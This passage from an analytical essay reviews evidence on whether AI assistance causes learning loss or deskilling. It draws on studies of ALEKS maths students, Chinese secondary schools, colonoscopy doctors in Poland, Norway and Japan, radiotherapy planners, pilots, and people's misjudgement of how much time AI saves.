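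Most of these experiments also taught people something new, so they are better evidence about missed learning than about skill loss. The fraction experiments come closest to testing skill loss because the participants were adults, many of whom had learned fractions long before. But fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so their scores probably fell because of a change in effort or expectations. That change might pass by the next morning, or it might become a habit.

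In a short experiment, the researcher also chooses which tool people use, but over a year people could switch from a guided tutor that withholds answers to a chatbot that supplies them. They might do so, judging by the students who pressed for answers in the proof course and the workers who rated the more useful interface as less helpful. But people may get better at using AI with experience. The workers in Kewenig and colleagues' study still gave clearer instructions after the panels were removed, though only within the same session.

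Longer records suggest that both patterns occur among people with access to similar tools. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. The data are observational, and people who reach elite teams differ from other programmers in many ways besides how they use AI.

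## Whether students learn less over years of AI use

If students learn a little less each time an AI does their homework, they should fall further behind over the years, and school records should show it. Two large 2026 studies looked for this effect, one in the records of an American maths platform and the other in the schools of a Chinese county. Both mainly provide evidence about missed learning.

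### Less time on problems a chatbot can solve

McGraw Hill's ALEKS program teaches maths to more than four million students a year and adapts to what each one seems to know. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million records of students working on ALEKS problems between 2015 and 2025. They couldn't see whether anyone used AI, so they compared two types of problem. A word problem is entirely text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students began using chatbots after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they should have become faster only at word problems.

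In simplified form, the researchers' model is

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT, for word problems only)

The topic effect accounts for lasting differences between topics, such as how hard they are. The quarter effect accounts for anything that changes the time spent on all problems in a given quarter, such as a software update. After accounting for both, β is the extra change per quarter for word problems. For college students β is −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time every quarter. Over eleven quarters this compounds to a factor of e^(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73.

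| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |

Time on graph problems stayed about the same. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later fall in time on word problems doesn't continue an older trend. If that trend would otherwise have continued, the true falls are larger, about 36% for college students and 37% for high school students. Rismanchian and colleagues think younger children changed less because they do less of their work alone and have less access to chatbots.

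The average fall of 27% could come from large time savings on some word problems rather than from every student working 27% faster. Because the model averages logarithms, the figure would be the same if students did about 14% of word problems in a tenth of the usual time or about 45% of them in half the time. The first pattern would be mostly copying, but the second could include students who ask for an explanation when they get stuck, and they may be learning perfectly well.

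### Worse answers under supervision

The evidence on learning comes from a related product, a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Students usually take it once without supervision, practise on the platform and then take it again. Some take the second test supervised by a person and others take it at home. One question in 30 is an extra that the software chooses regardless of the student's earlier answers, and Rismanchian and colleagues used only these extras to measure what students had retained. Under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98).

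A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer would take a student who gets 80% of questions right down to 75%, because the odds would drop from 4:1 to 3:1. For this student, the confidence interval runs from a fall of less than half a percentage point to one of 11 points. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes the result as a fall from about 80% to about 60% correct, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

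Comparing supervised and unsupervised tests helps check whether AI is responsible. If students had become quicker at word problems, or McGraw Hill had shortened the questions, students would also be quicker under supervision. But in supervised placement tests, the time they spent on word problems relative to graph problems hardly changed (95% confidence interval −3.0% to +3.1%), while in unsupervised tests it fell by 11.6%. This comparison uses 12.2 million answers, so it is strong evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching.

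Accuracy provides a second check. The odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85% on unsupervised extras but fell under supervision. A badly reworded question or a weaker year group would lower scores in both settings. Students who learn less because they practise with AI, and then use it again in unsupervised tests, would produce this split.

This reversal rules out many single explanations, but it could have two causes at once. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no explanation based on the platform, the curriculum or the year group fits it. Students might have become worse at word problems for a reason unrelated to AI, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures, and also have used AI in unsupervised tests. Supervised scores would then fall and unsupervised scores would rise, even if practising with AI had done no harm.

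The fall under supervision is also much less certain than the fall in study time. It rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions. When the researchers randomly shuffled which questions counted as word problems, 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. The supervised answers go back only to 2020, so the earlier trend is based on little more than two years of data, partly disrupted by the pandemic.

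The students who took the placement test are also different from those whose study time fell, so nobody can check whether the individuals who hurried through practice later gave wrong answers. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth was once an intern there. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company, because chatbots compete with ALEKS but the findings also imply that students now learn less from ALEKS than they used to.

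### Chinese students before and after they started

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 individual students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one Chinese county. Their working paper, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, is the source of many news reports about 27,000 Chinese students. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of homework and exam marks, and the time between opening and submitting each homework assignment. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

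For each month after a student started, the researchers estimated

effect = (change in users' marks since the month before they started) − (change in never-users' marks over the same months)

If users fell from 100 to 82 while never-users rose from 100 to 102, the estimate would be −20. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Before the users started using AI, the two groups' average exam marks were within about 0.2% of each other and moved in parallel, which makes the assumption more plausible.

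| Outcome | Time since starting | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 6 to 10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6 to 10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6 to 10 months | −20% |
| College entrance exam | two years or more | −18% |
| High school entrance exam | two years or more | −24% |

The percentages are relative to the average mark of students not using AI. On exams that used the same paper in every school, the loss was about 23%, so it can't have come from teachers changing their own exams. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%.

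Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. But 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months took less than 50 minutes, while hardly any non-users did. *The 50 Percent Problem*, a commentary on the study, claims that half of all students had completely outsourced their homework, but that figure applies only to users with more than five months' experience. Because students chose how long to spend, requiring them to spend more time might not restore what the faster ones lost.

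High school students lost less than students in the lower grades (17% against 24%), whereas on ALEKS, study time changed more among older students. Teachers in the county told the researchers that high school students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI. If so, a student's age may matter less than how much of their work is unsupervised.

The 20% fall in monthly marks is 1.4 standard deviations, which Gabriel Demombynes calls extraordinary for education research in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. A leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations. The Chinese figure is so large partly because it averages seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than marks in one subject do. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, or 22%, not far from the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found in their trial.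 These losses are still surprisingly large given that the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students who outsourced it probably outsourced other schoolwork too.

Demombynes also wonders whether some children turned to AI because their parents had left to find work elsewhere, which could have lowered their marks even without AI. The researchers reply that the marks of only five non-users in the whole sample ever fell by 20% within six months. So family upheavals are very unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain part of it.

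A more awkward problem is that some of the start dates students reported may be wrong. One analysis follows students who said they had started using generative AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county, came out only in August 2023. The estimated loss after five months of use was greatest in early 2023, at about 25%, even though these tools were then at their weakest and hardest to obtain. Teachers had asked students to check when they registered for their AI apps, but nobody verified the answers. Some students may have misremembered or counted older homework software as generative AI.

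This matters most for the entrance exams, because the large losses come from students who said they had started by June 2023. In a simpler comparison that ignores start dates and adjusts for earlier exam marks, users are 5% to 6% behind never-users on these exams. That is probably the safer estimate, although it mixes recent users with long-standing ones and doesn't remove every difference between students who choose AI and those who don't.

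### A test 45 days later

Unlike these two studies, *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) assigned AI use at random. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and he asked the others to avoid AI. About 45 days later, he gave a surprise test to the 85 students who came back. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right and the others got 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

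Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he didn't test anyone just after the talks. In his graphs of forgetting, he assumes that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have learned less in the first place, since they prepared for 3.2 hours and the others for 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap in scores from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. That adjustment can't isolate a separate effect of ChatGPT, because students who studied longer may also have been more motivated.

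The test makes the result harder to interpret. Each student prepared one topic, but the 20 questions covered all the topics evenly. If there were ten topics, only two questions would concern a student's own, yet the average gap between the groups was 2.2 questions. Students also heard some of their classmates' talks, and those without ChatGPT may have read more widely, but it is hard to see why this would produce such a large gap. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, although any cheating there would probably have narrowed the gap.

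Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, unlike those in the trial by Contractor and Reyes, where AI access improved learning. Students on ALEKS and in the Chinese schools also spent less time when they could use AI. These results fit the idea that AI reduces learning mainly when students use it to finish early, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### More users or deeper losses

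The word "cumulative" in the ALEKS results can mislead, because different students use the platform each quarter and a growing effect may only mean that more of them use AI. Suppose every AI user scores 10 points lower on supervised word problems from the first month, and the share of students who use AI rises steadily from zero to half. The average score then falls steadily by 5 points, although no student's loss grows. The fall in study time could grow in the same way.

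The Chinese data come closer to measuring how a loss builds up in one person. Monthly exam marks fell over the first six months of use and then levelled off. Among students who said they had started in October 2022, the loss shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were adapting. If the reported dates are roughly right, this is evidence against the idea that the loss keeps growing with each month of use, at least on exams about recently taught material.

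On entrance exams, which cover several years of lessons, the estimated loss was larger for students who had used AI for longer. A student who started in January 2025 could have missed only one term of the material, while one who started two years earlier could have missed most of it, so gaps could add up even while the monthly loss stays constant. But most students sat only one entrance exam after AI arrived, so this pattern comes from comparing students who started at different times. On average, the strongest students started two to three months earlier than the weakest, and strong students also lost more.

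The three studies together suggest that many students who choose how to use AI probably learn less than they would have without it. Barcaui's trial gives some evidence that the difference can last for weeks. The evidence that an individual student falls further behind with each year of use is weaker, because it depends mainly on entrance exams in one county and on dates that students reported from memory.

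### Missed learning or different students

Supervised ALEKS results could also have fallen because different students were taking the test. The model adjusts for the question and the quarter, but not for the student. Suppose one kind of student gets 80% of word problems right under supervision and another kind gets 60%, while both get 70% of graph problems right. If the second kind grows from none to a quarter of those tested, the average on word problems falls from 80% to 75%, a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer, even though no student has learned less. This might happen if colleges began to supervise students whose unsupervised results looked suspiciously good, since many of them would have used AI because they found word problems hard.

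Comparing each student's first and second tests would help, but the first is usually unsupervised, so AI may have inflated the starting score. The most useful data would come from colleges that have supervised both tests since before ChatGPT. Researchers could compare recent students with earlier ones who had the same starting scores. If recent students improve less than earlier ones on word problems but just as much on graph problems, a change in who takes the test can't easily explain the difference. It would then be much more likely that students are learning less during practice.

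If recent students gain as much as earlier ones on both types of problem but start lower on word problems, the practice sessions probably didn't cause the gap. Colleges may be testing a different mix of students, or recent students may have learned less at school. To tell which, we would need scores from supervised tests that the same students took before they first used AI.

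## Whether trained professionals lose skills they had

Finding out whether experts lose a skill requires records of how well they worked without AI, both before and after it was introduced, which studies of students can't provide. Few workplaces keep such records, but colonoscopy clinics often do.

### Why colonoscopy suits the question

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing the camera. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. Computer-aided detection is AI software that analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It only helps the doctor notice polyps, and the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

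Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer, so a loss of this skill would matter to patients. AI assistance usually raises the rate while it is in use. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one randomised trial in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

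Some clinics use the AI for only part of their work, so the same doctors still examine other patients unaided. These examinations can serve as tests of the doctors' unaided skill, without anyone having to arrange a special test. However, how often a doctor finds adenomas depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If a doctor's patients are older on average than before, the doctor will find more adenomas without having become more skilled.

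### Fewer adenomas on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from roughly the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 procedures after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

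Before they had AI, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). If AI caused the drop, these doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier in about 60 of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

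On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was 2.9 points more than on days without it but less than the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may overstate the benefit of AI because doctors who use it on some patients may do worse on the patients in the comparison group. If the doctors did worse with AI than they had before its introduction, adopting it would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about assisted performance. But the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02).

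### Other explanations for the Polish fall

The result on AI days is also a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors' unassisted rate had really fallen to 22.4% and AI had added its usual 8 points, they should have found adenomas in about 30% of patients on AI days, but they found them in only 25.3%.

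The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate with or without AI. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

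Alternatively, the doctors may have become less thorough whether or not they were using AI. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so a doctor who inspects the bowel hastily will miss adenomas even with its help. AI could have made the doctors complacent, or they may have hurried because the clinics were busier. Data on how long they took to withdraw the camera would help distinguish these explanations from a change in patients, but the researchers had none.

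A few doctors also account for much of the fall. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, though the men's drop could be chance. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Their statistical model allows for some doctors finding more adenomas than others, but apparently not for some changing more than others, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

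Detection probably fell too quickly for forgetting to be the cause. These doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies unaided. At the learning rate in Caosun and Aral's example, someone who uses AI for half her work would lose about 4% of her skill in three months, whereas detection in Poland fell by 21%. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. The effect would resemble the drop that Liu and colleagues measured in people who had just lost access to a chatbot. A lapse of attention would harm patients just as much as forgetting, but it might pass much sooner.

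Sánchez grades evidence on AI in medicine by its strength, and seems right to class findings like this one as a signal, meaning that they come from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

### A trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. The researchers expected AI to raise detection and hoped the gain would remain after the AI was removed.

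They counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Across all 5,013 procedures, the results were:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group's unassisted results changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The odds ratios in the table account for differences between doctors but not between their patients.

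For the inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio shows almost no lasting gain, and it is a better guide than the percentages, which suggest a gain of 4.4 points. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, and they had found relatively few polyps from the start. The last-phase average therefore comes mostly from doctors who had always found more. If each doctor had done the same share of the procedures as in the first phase, that average would have been about 30%, slightly below the first-phase average.

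The inexperienced group may also have missed some learning. Their procedures in the last phase took place, on average, 17 months after those in the first, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve. Their patients in the last phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make it easier to find a polyp, so the doctors could have lost a little skill even though their results did not change. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 procedures, which would mean the group had less left to learn.

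The fall of 1.1 points among the experienced doctors is small, and a change in patients could explain about half of it. Fewer people in the last phase had come for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of those patients. However, the experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Removing an AI has little effect on doctors who pay little attention to it, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to experts who come to rely on one.

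### How far the two studies disagree

The fall in Poland and the finding of no change in Norway are compatible, because the two confidence intervals for experienced doctors overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28.4%, odds ratios in this range mean a fall of 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points, which is large enough to matter to patients. The Norwegian trial makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely in its own setting, but it doesn't exclude a modest one. The difference between the two odds ratios also falls just short of statistical significance.

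| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI during the later measurement | still in use on other days | withdrawn |
| What counted as a find | an adenoma of any size | a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

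Pedersen and colleagues emphasize most whether doctors still had access to the AI. A Polish doctor working without AI one day might have used it the day before and expected it again the next, while the Norwegian doctors knew it had been withdrawn. If AI mainly makes people less attentive, their attention could return once they stop expecting help, and both studies would be right. The Norwegian data could partly test this, because a temporary loss should be largest in each doctor's first few procedures after the AI was withdrawn. An average over a hundred or more procedures could hide that loss.

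The different outcome measures could also explain the difference. The Norwegian study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, as estimated by the doctors themselves, while the Polish study also counted small adenomas. If less attentive doctors mainly miss small growths, the loss would show up only in the Polish measure. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after AI was introduced, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. This is consistent with doctors missing only less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval also allows a fall or rise of about half.

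The doctors' exposure to AI is harder to reconcile with a loss of skill. The Polish doctors averaged about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, not counting some early ones that the researchers excluded. The experienced Norwegians averaged 181. If skill fell a little with each assisted procedure, the Norwegians should have lost more. They might have lost less because they ignored the AI or recovered after they stopped using it, but the difference also fits a change in the Polish patients.

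Neither study had a control group of doctors who never used AI. The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of AI can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed over those months. The Polish study has the same problem, though over a shorter period. The studies cover thousands of patients, but 19 and 13 doctors are a small sample for conclusions about a profession. Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, three got worse and three got better.

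### Three years of alternating in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked detection for three years at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors. In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the rest showed no significant change. If AI lowers unassisted detection for as long as doctors keep using it on other patients, detection in those rooms should have fallen.

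This is evidence against Pedersen and colleagues' suggestion, because these doctors kept their skill without giving up AI. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study covered one hospital and that its team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish fall as happening after AI was withdrawn, and mainly to less experienced doctors. The Polish clinics were still using AI, and all the doctors were experienced.

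A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and found more of the larger adenomas there. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI, even though the researchers had matched the two groups on recorded characteristics. This seems the more likely explanation for such a large difference, because an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook. If so, the hospital's detection rates may depend as much on which patients it examined as on how well its doctors performed.

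### Specialists who plan radiotherapy

An AI that produces a first draft takes away more practice than polyp detection, which leaves most of the doctor's work unchanged. Ehsan and colleagues spent a year following cancer specialists whose hospital system had introduced software that drafts radiotherapy plans. These plans must deliver enough radiation to kill a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Of the 42 participants, 34 were doctors, physicists or dosimetrists (the staff who design the plans) and eight were administrators.

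Planning became 15% faster and the plans became slightly better. But the researchers watched one dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, stop after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor told them, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI to stay in practice, much as Bainbridge's operators ran their plant by hand on night shifts.

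The study is good evidence that people practised less and thought they were getting worse, but only one exercise tested their skill directly. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and they managed it but took longer than they used to. The paper gives no times for the exercise or for their work before the AI was introduced, so readers can't tell how much slower they were. The interviews also asked about changes in skill, which may have encouraged people to report them. Partway through the year, the researchers added a feature that showed how colleagues had handled similar cases, and some participants said it sharpened their manual skills. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the feature.

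Specialists in the same field don't all share these worries. King's College London's *Healthcare professionals welcome AI in cancer treatment* describes a study in which radiotherapy staff were overwhelmingly positive about AI that outlines healthy organs on scans. They liked that the AI did the routine first draft and left them responsible for correcting it. But in a US survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These opinions don't measure how well people can still work without AI.

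### Pilots in automated cockpits

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI, so their experience may suggest what many years of AI use could do to doctors' skills. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' manual skills held up better than reasoning skills such as recognising that an instrument had failed, even when pilots said they rarely flew by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the reasoning tasks.

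If the same holds in medicine, doctors would still be able to handle a camera but would get worse at noticing what it shows. Attention might also matter more than forgetting, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. But autopilots and navigation computers follow fixed rules, and pilots have regular simulator checks that most professions lack. Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot at only one point in a career, with no earlier result for comparison, so some pilots may never have been good at the tasks they failed, rather than having lost the skill.

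### What would settle the colonoscopy dispute

A large American study came close to providing the missing control group. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which hospitals in the Veterans Affairs network would get the AI. But they had no record of whether doctors used it in a particular procedure, according to a summary from the American Gastroenterological Association, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Without that record, nobody can identify the unassisted colonoscopies at hospitals with the AI and compare them with those at hospitals that never had it.

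To settle the disagreement, a trial would have to randomly assign some doctors to use AI on half their days and others to work without it throughout, then take AI away from the first group. It would need to count both adenomas of any size and polyps of at least 5 millimetres. Detecting a loss of 3 points would take about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each group, and more to account for differences between doctors.

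Suppose both groups start by finding adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies. If the doctors who use AI fall to 22% on their days without it, while the others stay at 28%, AI caused the Polish fall. If the AI group then returns to 28% after losing the AI, the Norwegian result is also right, and the loss is temporary. If they stay at 22%, the Norwegian trial missed a lasting loss, perhaps because its experienced doctors had never relied on the AI. But if the two groups' rates stay equal throughout, with a margin of error of only a point or two, the Polish fall probably came from a change in patients, busier clinics or chance.

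## Why the people affected and their employers may not notice

A doctor who notices that she finds fewer polyps without the AI can switch it off more often, or look more carefully when it is off, without waiting for a trial. In the radiotherapy study, one participant already made a plan by hand every week to stay in practice. Employers could also schedule some unassisted work. If most people or their employers notice a loss and respond like this, losses will usually stay small, and there is less reason to follow users for years.

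### What people judge their skill by

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that experts may not notice they are losing skill. A surgeon who has stopped operating knows that she is out of practice. But if she operates every week with an AI that suggests techniques and guides her instruments, she may not see that she has stopped making some of the decisions herself. Because her operations go well, she may believe her skills are as sharp as ever and never ask how she would manage alone.

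The analyst is in the same position. She judges herself mostly by how good her reports are and how hard they are to write. The reports keep improving and have become easier to write, but neither change is much evidence of her skill. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 2005 study in which Koriat and Bjork found that people become overconfident when material feels easy to take in. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) applies this to AI. Difficulty normally prompts people to check whether they understand something, and an instant, fluent answer removes the difficulty. The review found small to moderate declines in self-judgement in the literature.

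Comparing someone with their colleagues reveals little about lost skill if they all use the same assistant. Suppose all ten analysts in a department come to score ten points lower when they work without it. A manager who ranks them will see the same order as before. Only a colleague who had avoided the assistant would stand out, and only on a day when everyone worked without it.

Missed learning is even harder to notice, because the person is still improving. In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who practised without AI improved by 1.95 correct items a minute between the first unassisted test and the last. People who could get AI help cheaply improved by 1.32. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, nobody in the second group could have noticed that they had learned less than they would have without AI. People in the study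 also did better with AI than they later did alone, so anyone who judged them by their assisted work would have overestimated their unassisted skill.

Macnamara and colleagues described their paper as a theoretical perspective and wrote that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. They reasoned from older automation, mainly autopilots, and from Messeri and Crockett's argument that AI can give people illusions of understanding. They listed awareness of skill loss among the questions researchers should answer.

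*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated system that did not involve AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A large loss of skill can evidently stay hidden for years in daily work, although some of the accountants may have suspected it.

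### Misjudging what the AI contributes

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can judge how much time AI saves them. The study recruited 1,237 American adults online and used 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarising an article. Of these adults, 401 only predicted how long the tasks would take, alone and with help. The helper was an AI for some of them and another, highly intelligent participant for others. The remaining 836 did the tasks, either alone or with the model GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer ran. The researchers discarded wrong and careless answers.

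Tasks done with AI took about as long overall as tasks done alone, although people had expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds a task and a human helper to save 17.1. The tasks done with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted. AI did save 26 seconds on the harder tasks, but on one logic problem, where people expected it to save more than two minutes, those who used it took almost two minutes longer.

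AI made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake reduced effort for reduced time. Similarly, an analyst who finds her reports easier to write with AI could wrongly conclude that she is getting better at writing them.

However, one of their results suggests that people have a fair idea of what they can do alone. Predictions of how long the tasks would take *without* AI were accurate to within 3 seconds on average. But this average combines errors that offset each other, since people underestimated tasks that involved processing information by 29 seconds and overestimated tasks that involved creating content by 24. Most of the people who made predictions also didn't do the tasks themselves, so the study measures what people expect of AI and doesn't show whether experience corrects those expectations. And it measured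 time on tasks of under five minutes, which is very different from measuring professional skill.

People may also misjudge how much they delegate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. An analyst who misjudged her use by as much would think she did two thirds of her work herself when she did about half.

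In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran an experiment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They studied 16 programmers who had used AI on their own work for weeks. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and the researchers chose at random which tasks they could do with AI.

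| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In a follow-up to the study that found the slowdown, METR (2026) estimated that newer tools shortened tasks by 18% for programmers from the original group. The confidence interval includes zero, and METR considers the data very weak because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. The programmers' original misjudgement is still instructive because it was about 40 percentage points and persisted through many hours of experience.

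The programmers were reasonable judges of their work in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, and they recorded those times themselves. But each programmer did only about 15 tasks, which ranged from minutes to hours, and never did the same task both with and without AI, so nobody could have detected a 19% difference. Someone who is losing a skill has the same problem, because she can't see how she would have done without the AI.

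Knowing about such errors may help people correct them. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had raised the value of their work. METR suspects this was because they remembered the earlier trial, though their tasks may also have been different.

### What one doctor's records can show

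A doctor in a colonoscopy clinic has more than impressions to go on, because the clinic counts how often she finds an adenoma. Suppose her true detection rate without AI falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, the average change in the Polish study. The number of unassisted colonoscopies she needs in each period, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, is

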